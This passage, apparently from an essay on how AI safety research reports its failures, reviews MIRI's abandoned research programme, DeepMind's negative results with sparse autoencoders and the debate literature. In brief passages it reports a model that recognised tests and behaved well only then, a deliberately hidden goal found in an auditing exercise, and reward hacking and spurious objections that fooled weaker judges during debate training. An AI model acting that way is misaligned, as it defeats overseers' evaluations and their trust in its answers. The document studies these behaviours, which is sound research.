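For the next two years, outsiders had to judge the programme mainly by MIRI's growth and its leaders' confidence. Spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019, and the research team doubled in two years. This growth showed that MIRI had generous donors and believed in its plans, but not that the research was working.

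MIRI (2019) gave its most detailed progress report that December, in an appeal for another $1 million. Soares wrote that progress had been "slower than expected", but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. As an example of what encouraged him, he described discovering that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed, but he thought they would come reasonably soon. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

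A year later, in MIRI's annual update (MIRI, 2020), Soares concluded that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's implementation, the inherent difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow for the time he thought remained before AGI. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work and others were moving to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a plan to scale back.

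In 2019, Soares told donors about the delay and his disappointment while he was asking them for money, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding the trouble. But "steady progress" described his own sense of becoming less confused, which outsiders couldn't check, and a team can become less confused about a framework that never proves useful. Soares had acknowledged in 2018 that people would have to judge this kind of progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

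Lack of money was not why MIRI gave up the work. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its forecast of $6.8 million, mainly because it had moved staff during the pandemic. By December it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another supporter of AI safety work) and about $1.1 million from other donors. These sums cover the whole institute, not just the failed programme. MIRI budgeted between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021 and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

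### What outsiders could learn

Donors and job applicants learned from the 2020 statement that the people who knew the programme best no longer believed in it enough to make it their priority. The statement was less useful to another researcher who wanted to replace gradient descent with something safer. If MIRI's implementation was at fault, a more capable team might succeed with the same idea. If the subject was too difficult, the researcher might need more people or more time, and if the theory was wrong, the researcher should drop it. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, so even the people with access to all the work couldn't settle which explanation was right.

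Outsiders had much less information. The 2018 and 2020 updates describe what MIRI hoped to build, but they give few details about what it built, how many approaches it tried or where they failed. Individual researchers may have described parts of the work elsewhere, but someone relying on the updates alone could spend months on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned. Taylor's post also has gaps, including how much time her colleagues spent on AAMLS, but it at least links to some of the work she thought had led nowhere.

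MIRI could probably have told outsiders more without disclosing anything dangerous. It already rated its public research from 1 to 5. A similar rating for its private work, or a count of the approaches it had tried and dropped, would have revealed almost nothing about its methods. Either would have given donors firmer evidence than Soares's sense of progress.

There is still a reasonable case for the policy. Few other people were attempting anything similar, so publishing the details might have saved very little duplicated work. The possible harm from spreading a powerful idea was much larger than that benefit, at least if MIRI was right about the danger of AGI. Anyone who accepts that argument would expect some useful failures to stay private for the sake of caution. But outsiders can't check whether MIRI had any ideas worth hiding, and if the theory was flawed, publishing it might have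 let an outside critic spot the flaw sooner.

The policy may also have cost MIRI money. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in about $601,000, short of the $1 million target and down from $947,000 the year before. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors had either objected to the policy or felt unable to compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. It also listed seven other possible causes, including lower cryptocurrency prices and changes to American tax law, and MIRI didn't know how much each had mattered. The shortfall suggests that some donors saw the lack of published research as a reason for doubt instead of assuming that the unpublished work was going well.

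Taylor stopped working on AAMLS about a year after its launch, while the later, private programme lasted more than three years. Secrecy may have prolonged the private programme, but that programme also had more money and the enthusiasm of MIRI's leaders, and theoretical research can reasonably take years. Those leaders might have persisted just as long if they had published everything.

### The move away from research

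MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while continuing to support, on a smaller scale, both agent foundations and the programme begun in 2017. Even after that programme failed, MIRI's research leaders were pessimistic in 2020 about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and they didn't expect their next project to resemble the approaches popular elsewhere.

In 2023 the institute changed direction, and early the next year its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers anywhere would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. The institute therefore planned to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main policy goal would be an international agreement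 to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

The failed programme influenced this decision, but so did faster progress in AI and the change in public opinion. MIRI also survived the failure financially. It held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024, when it reported that it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). It continued to fund some alignment research, although it had become more doubtful that the work would succeed unless governments first gave researchers more time.

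## Google DeepMind's 2025 retreat from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an experiment in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes. They also discussed possible explanations for the result and announced their decision to deprioritize SAE research. Their post is the fullest public example in AI safety of a negative result reported together with a change of priorities. MIRI, by comparison, told its donors that a research programme had largely failed but not what its researchers had tried.

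Before moving away from SAEs, the Google DeepMind team had designed new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, according to its December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Most of that effort went into the trade-off between how accurately an SAE rebuilds a model's activations and how few active features it uses. The team found designs that improved this trade-off, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful for anything.

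### Choosing a test

Smith and colleagues couldn't check their SAEs against a list of the concepts a model uses, because no such list exists and they weren't sure one could. They were confident that SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce. But when they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, the active features often had no clear explanation. Some features also had strange gaps, for example where a more specific feature activated in place of a general one.

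The DeepMind team decided to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were already useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help people catch a deceptive model, SAEs should make some present task easier. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, where they could measure success objectively and SAEs had a plausible advantage. Even a result slightly worse than the baseline would have been encouraging, provided that the SAEs worked in a substantially different way.

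The DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they thought that a probe limited to a few SAE features would learn fewer spurious patterns from its training examples than an ordinary linear probe. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, which SAE features ought to capture. They thought SAE probes might do better than linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, though they didn't expect this on familiar ones.

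### Detecting harmful intent

The experiment used a nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The team collected harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets and made them harder to tell apart. They combined some harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful prompts harmless while keeping the alarming text, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in it.

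| | Familiar data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of adversarial text | Two different jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless alterations | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |

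A prompt kept its harmful label even if the jailbreak worked, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted rather than whether the model would refuse.

The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. This score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so the probe misranked about one pair in a thousand on the out-of-distribution data. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple tool did so well on a task that had seemed complex.

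The best single SAE feature did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't properly separate even the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The SAE probes had learned more of the spurious patterns in the training data than the linear probe had, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

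The Gemma Scope SAEs might have lacked the right features because they were trained on ordinary text, which contains few chatbot conversations. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Further variations, such as resetting some features before fine-tuning, made no clear difference, though the team suspected that its data might have been too noisy to reveal small improvements.

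The DeepMind researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 below a probe trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs were evidently discarding some information about harmful intent, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

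SAEs did help find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed this using only linear probes, without reading through the data.

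Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe. If the team had left the flaws in, the probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with ordinary probes, and Smith and colleagues thought the same method would probably have worked in their own case.

### From the result to the decision

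Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but wrote that the experiment alone would not have justified a change of direction. Other researchers had recently reported that SAEs did badly at other kinds of probing, at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Technical faults in SAEs were also accumulating, and the team doubted that researchers could fix them all.

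The team worried more about the shortage of successes than about any single failure. SAEs had beaten proper baselines mostly on niche or contrived tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns used to search text). They showed more promise in auditing models, suggesting hypotheses about datasets and removing concepts from image generators. But the team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it "should not be so hard" to find convincing cases.

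This was a reasonable way to deal with the attribution problem. A bug or a badly chosen dataset could explain one failure, but probably not failures at probing, unlearning and steering as well, even allowing for some overlap between the groups. The argument from missing successes is harder to assess without knowing how many attempts were made. Smith and colleagues had no count, although they knew the field well enough to make a good guess.

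When the Google DeepMind team deprioritised sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it paused its work on understanding and improving them and moved to other problems, such as working out what fine-tuning changes inside a model, studying models that researchers have trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. The team kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if somebody made progress on their main faults. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not claim that they were useless or that other people should stop working on them. It acknowledged that it couldn't reliably tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

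The DeepMind team recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs spend less effort on the reconstruction trade-off and more on understanding why SAEs failed at practical tasks. They praised Matryoshka SAEs, which made a fairly small change to the training objective and seemed to reduce one of the known faults substantially.

Because the post was an informal update, the team could also include work it did not plan to finish. Features that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens are often hard to interpret, and one part of the post described a change to SAE training that discourages them. The team had not tested whether the change helped with any practical task. A reader objected that it might be splitting up meaningful features only to make them look tidier. A team member agreed that this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they had been continuing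 with SAEs, but had thought it better to release the idea than not.

The post was received better than a researcher with a null result might expect. A forum editor promoted it and praised it for reporting negative results and for being careful about how much those results had changed the team's mind.

### What the experiment did not test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In an exchange on X that was copied into the comments, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had explained that people originally hoped SAEs would reveal concepts in a model that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and break the model's activations down completely into such concepts. He said the experiment had tested the second and third hopes.

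Marks disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE broke down a model's activations perfectly, a probe limited to a few of its features might not handle unfamiliar prompts any better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the team had tested a claim about classifiers, that they work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought there had never been a strong reason to believe this claim, but he was still glad that the team had done the experiment.

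A perfect SAE could fail this test if the people who labelled the prompts used an irregular definition of "harmful". For example, a model might track danger, anger and illegality, and an SAE might have one flawless feature for each. If the labels don't follow any simple combination of the three, a probe limited to those features will make mistakes, while an ordinary probe can use everything else in the activations to approximate the labels. One reader made a similar point by supposing that the model's own concept of harmfulness had a correlation of 0.98 with the one behind the labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would be working correctly but would still score worse than the ordinary probe. This reader suggested testing how well the probes predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

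Smith and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They listed four explanations for their result and guessed that several were true at once. First, harmful intent might not reduce to a few simple concepts. Second, if it did, the SAEs might have learned those concepts badly. Third, they might have missed some of the concepts. Fourth, the SAEs might represent spurious correlations in the data as cleanly as the real signal, so a probe would not favor the signal. Better SAEs would help with the second and third problems but not the first, and the fourth would require someone to remove the misleading features by hand.

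How much a loss to the linear probe counts against an SAE depends on how often a good SAE would also lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an SAE has a 50 percent chance of being good and that a poor one would lose 90 percent of the time. If a good SAE would lose only 20 percent of the time, a loss lowers the chance that the SAE is good to 18 percent. If Marks is right and a good SAE would lose, say, 70 percent of the time, a loss lowers it only to 44 percent. Readers can therefore agree that the experiment was careful, and agree about every score, but still disagree about what it means for SAEs.

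Nanda replied that this experiment alone had not changed his mind, and that it was awkward to present one experiment alongside a conclusion that rested on many. He also defended the test on the grounds that people care about detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if the SAEs had come a close second, but a large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAEs were bad. He said his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and he asked for suggestions of better tasks.

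Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the work with Lewis Smith, gave up more of the original ambition. He now saw SAEs as similar to clustering, which sorts data into groups without predefined categories. Clustering gives a useful first impression, but the groups often have odd boundaries. Once a researcher knows what to look for, a method trained on labelled examples will probably do better. Marks largely agreed. He had always treated SAEs this way, and he accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to reconsider.

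Marks drew a broader conclusion than the team did from cases where a linear probe that only classifies prompts beats an SAE. He didn't count such a probe as interpretability, because it doesn't explain anything about the model. He argued that its success should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, because the task never needed interpretability. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

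Marks also described a test he would consider fair. Suppose a classifier guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender, and nobody has data that separates the two. A researcher who can tell which SAE features concern gender can switch them off, but an ordinary probe doesn't allow this. Marks and his collaborators had done this successfully. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks acknowledged that this made the task look easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

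The dispute shows how readers can read too much into a published failure. The experiment supports the claim that, on this task, a few features from these SAEs made a worse detector than a linear probe. Someone who knows only the headline might conclude that SAEs do not find a model's concepts, which goes well beyond the evidence. Readers can also count the same evidence twice. The team based its decision partly on failures that other groups had already published, so a reader who knows of those failures learns less from the decision than its prominence suggests. At the rates in the worked example from earlier sections, four failures lower the chance that an agenda is sound from 50 percent to 13 percent. A reader who then counts the decision as a fifth failure will put the chance at 9 percent. That estimate falls further each time the reader counts a repeat of the announcement as new evidence.

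### What the team thought nine months later

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs. It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tasks to measure its progress. In the six months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 paper on SAEs, the team's scores kept improving, but it learned little about whether SAEs could make a model's activations interpretable.

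The team had been using a measure on which SAEs could improve without anyone finding out whether they were useful, so for much of 2024 the most informative failures had not happened yet. This differs from the file-drawer explanation for the delay, because the team doesn't describe ignoring or hiding accumulated failures.

The essay also describes a later case in which Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and the rate unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. SAEs did no better than this method. The DeepMind team wrote that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make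 this kind of steering easier.

But the team also listed successes. Researchers had used SAEs to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help discover a goal that colleagues had deliberately hidden in a model. Work with close relatives of SAEs had revealed that a model was planning ahead. Some of these successes have weaknesses. In the hidden-goal exercise, for example, the researchers could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, and Marks had already noted that an ordinary search by meaning was a good baseline. SAE probes also seemed better than the alternatives at one task, detecting personal information, although they did worse when all the data was in English.

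The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, but that a researcher with a specific question should build a dataset to answer it. It cut back on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, and it doubted it could have reached this view with any confidence without practical tests.

The team now recommends starting with a practical task and trying simple methods, such as prompting and linear probes, before inventing anything complicated. It advises researchers who prefer to explore to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. Continuing after that should be a deliberate choice. The team thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas.

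A commenter objected that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team had conceded in the essay that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. The two-week rule would probably end weak agendas sooner, but it might also cut some good ones short, and nobody has measured how often either would happen.

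### Tougher tests and some better results

Researchers elsewhere have since put SAEs through harder tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes an experiment that avoids Marks's objection. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether an SAE had found them. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and level of activity.

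All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as good reconstruction. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 percent of them, while one of the others found three out of 3,200.

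These numbers support the DeepMind team's criticism of its old measure, because an SAE could reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most of the features it was supposed to find. They also suggest that bad SAEs could explain at least part of the probing failures. But the near-perfect result in the easier version shows the method can work under some conditions. The artificial features also occur independently of one another, so they may be unlike those in a real model.

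In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, some of the partly random SAEs tested on a real language model came close to ordinary ones on measures besides probing. The best version started each feature's direction at random and kept it close to that starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. In that test, researchers try, for instance, to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

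However, "close" allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and in one design the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does achieve something, though less than the usual scores imply. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

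Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) questioned another common measure, the interpretability of an SAE's features, in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether the ones with more interpretable features were also better for steering. The link was weak. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one was better for steering only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

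Wang and colleagues then tried choosing features by how strongly each one changed the model's predictions for the next word. This raised steering scores by an average of 53 percent over the best existing selection method. Among these features, interpretability no longer predicted how well an SAE would steer, which weakens the case for judging SAEs by their interpretability scores. The improvement makes steering with SAEs more promising and adds to the evidence that poor feature selection caused some earlier steering failures. It doesn't show that SAEs beat simpler ways of steering, because the comparison was with other SAE methods.

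### Whether publication changed what people worked on

The DeepMind team would presumably have changed its priorities even if it had published nothing, so the effect of publication has to be judged by what other researchers did. The evidence on that is thin. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the number of SAE papers before and after March 2025. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because papers take months to appear and the total would include both *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and the study by Wang and colleagues.

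Estimates of staff numbers can't show whether researchers moved from reverse-engineering models to the pragmatic kind of interpretability that the DeepMind team now favours. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the number of full-time researchers trying to reverse-engineer models at 100 to 200. Its web version gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. These are rough figures for a single year, and neither category corresponds to SAEs.

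The most direct evidence about SAE research activity comes from the DeepMind team itself and suggests growth. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) introduced a new collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, and said they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". The collection covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying the project involved training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data.

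Google DeepMind invested heavily in Gemma Scope 2, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools. The team was supplying SAEs for other people to use, which fits its view that they are good for exploration. It had not abandoned SAEs, and the release did not mean that it had changed its mind about the earlier results.

Publishing the DeepMind results seems to have influenced what some researchers tested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the DeepMind post among the negative results that made it important to find out whether SAEs recover meaningful features. The failure could not have given other people a reason to run a better experiment if it had stayed in DeepMind's internal documents.

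The result also drew attention to linear probes, the baseline that outperformed the SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggested that developers could use probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute, and Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that he had become "a big convert to probes". The baseline turned out to be the more useful discovery, which a report describing only the SAEs' failures would have missed.

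After prominent researchers published several failures and explained why they were cutting back, other people kept using SAEs, apparently in growing numbers, and kept trying to improve them. This suggests that hidden failures were not the main thing keeping SAE research going. Many of these people had good reasons to continue, since SAEs had produced real discoveries, the known failures concerned tasks that some researchers had never cared about, and anyone could download trained SAEs for free. Less flattering motives, such as reluctance to waste years of expertise, may also have contributed, but they don't depend on ignorance of the failures either.

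Unpublished failures may still have mattered before 2025. Other groups could have tried SAEs on practical tasks in 2023 or 2024, seen them fail and not reported it. The DeepMind team might have run its own test sooner if it had known of such failures. SAE research might also have grown even faster without the DeepMind post. And SAEs were unusually popular, with enough researchers to produce several independent tests within a few months. In an agenda with only two or three teams, one unpublished failure could be most of the evidence.

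## Published failures that changed an agenda without ending it: debate and adversarial training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by moving to other problems. Researchers working on *debate*, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have published several failures since 2020 and mostly responded by redesigning their experiments. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, tried to build an almost perfectly reliable text filter, described its results too favourably, and later corrected itself publicly.

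### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth.

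The proposal was attractive because it might let a human judge settle questions whose full justification was far too long to read. The debaters could pick out the step they disagreed about, break it into smaller steps, and continue until they reached a claim simple enough for the judge to check. But the mathematical results behind this idea assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

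*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters avoided awkward questions, the researchers made them state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round.

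They found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem using RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody has published them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. The debater picks some value $X$ and argues that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

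A judge can't easily tell whether an argument is honest by checking a few steps. In an invented example, a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, and the judge has time to check ten steps at random. The chance that all ten are sound is 99 percent, compared with 100 percent for an honest argument. A judge who starts out 50 percent confident that the argument is honest and finds no mistake should therefore end up 50.3 percent confident.

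Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than the proof on the other side. They were more worried that people could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones. Other researchers had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier, but the observation that ordinary debaters could exploit it was new.

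Barnes and Christiano called their original hope "overly optimistic". They now thought a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. Debate might still help people check arguments they couldn't follow unaided, but this was a much narrower claim than their original one.

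### Two null results on reading questions

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler form of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one, both with supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, they saw the passage alone, the passage with the quotations, or the passage with both the quotations and the arguments.

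Workers who saw only the story were right 63 to 70 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the incorrect answer. Adding quotations raised this to between 72 and 74 percent. When workers also saw the arguments, they were right 68 to 72 percent of the time, so the arguments did not improve accuracy over quotations alone. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, so that each side could point out the other's mistakes.

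They tested this suggestion six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers selected the better half of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and allowed them to abstain. It paid to abstain unless a judge was at least 60 percent sure under the weaker incentive, or 75 percent sure under the stronger one.

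| What judges saw, besides the story and quotations | Incentive to abstain | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weaker | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Arguments and rebuttals | Weaker | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Nothing | Stronger | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Arguments and rebuttals | Stronger | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a benefit of a few points, but judges with arguments answered correctly slightly less often under both incentives.

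Parrish and colleagues put the null finding in both titles, where a newcomer skimming a list of papers would almost certainly see it. They also released the arguments and judgments from the single-turn study. They did not claim to have refuted debate in general, and thought it might still help with, for example, highly technical questions.

### Changing the experiment

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but changed the test in three main ways. Judges could no longer read the story, only the passages the debaters quoted. A debate could continue for as many rounds as the judge wanted, so debaters always had to expect a reply. Judges could also question the debaters between rounds. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

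Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 *consultancies*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and has a 50 percent chance of being assigned the wrong one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). However, the conditions were not fully controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

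The new result is compatible with the null results because the baselines were different. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with letting judges look for the answer themselves. Michael and colleagues used judges who couldn't do that, and compared debate with advice from someone who lied half the time. Debate can help a judge more than an unreliable adviser does and still add nothing for a judge who has the story and a few good quotations.

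The 2023 study also reported a null result. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and it argued poorly for wrong answers, which made its consultancies less misleading than human ones. Michael and colleagues expected debate to have a larger advantage once models became more persuasive.

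*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies that tested this with AI debaters and got different results. In 2024 Khan and others hid the source text from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that selecting for persuasive debaters helped further. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton included tasks with no hidden text, on which debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. The benefit seen in 2023 therefore seems to depend partly on debaters having access to evidence that the judge can't see.

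None of these experiments solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of it, but their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting from a short story, which isn't possible in a long chain of physical reasoning.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a theoretical solution called prover–estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. In the invented example above, an honest estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37 percent, so the estimator could reject the conclusion without knowing where the flaw was. The prover would have to show that the estimates were wrong, which is difficult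 if the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either.

This rule could also penalize an honest argument with 1,000 delicate steps. The guarantee therefore applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in the estimates, a restriction similar to the one Barnes and Christiano accepted in 2020. One reader admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

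### Debate in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. They used questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and recorded judges' beliefs beforehand to see whether debate changed them. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no improvement. This is encouraging, although 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

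Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote that the benefit for human judges carried over to related questions that had not been debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence of that effect.

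Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model instead of only testing whether debate helped a judge. They trained the model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. In ordinary training of this kind, the model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is called *reward hacking*. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3 percent.

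In their first attempts, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because length swayed the judge. The researchers fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, although they acknowledged that the limit could prevent a critic from explaining a real mistake properly. They thought debate training would probably teach models to fool the judge unless researchers took precautions like this. Another team, working at about the same time, found that its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

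Six years after *Debate update*, researchers had found conditions in which debate helps, but they had not restored the original hope that it could check arguments of any size. The failures had led them to specify more precisely who the judge should be, what the debaters should know and how much they could write.

### Redwood's injury filter

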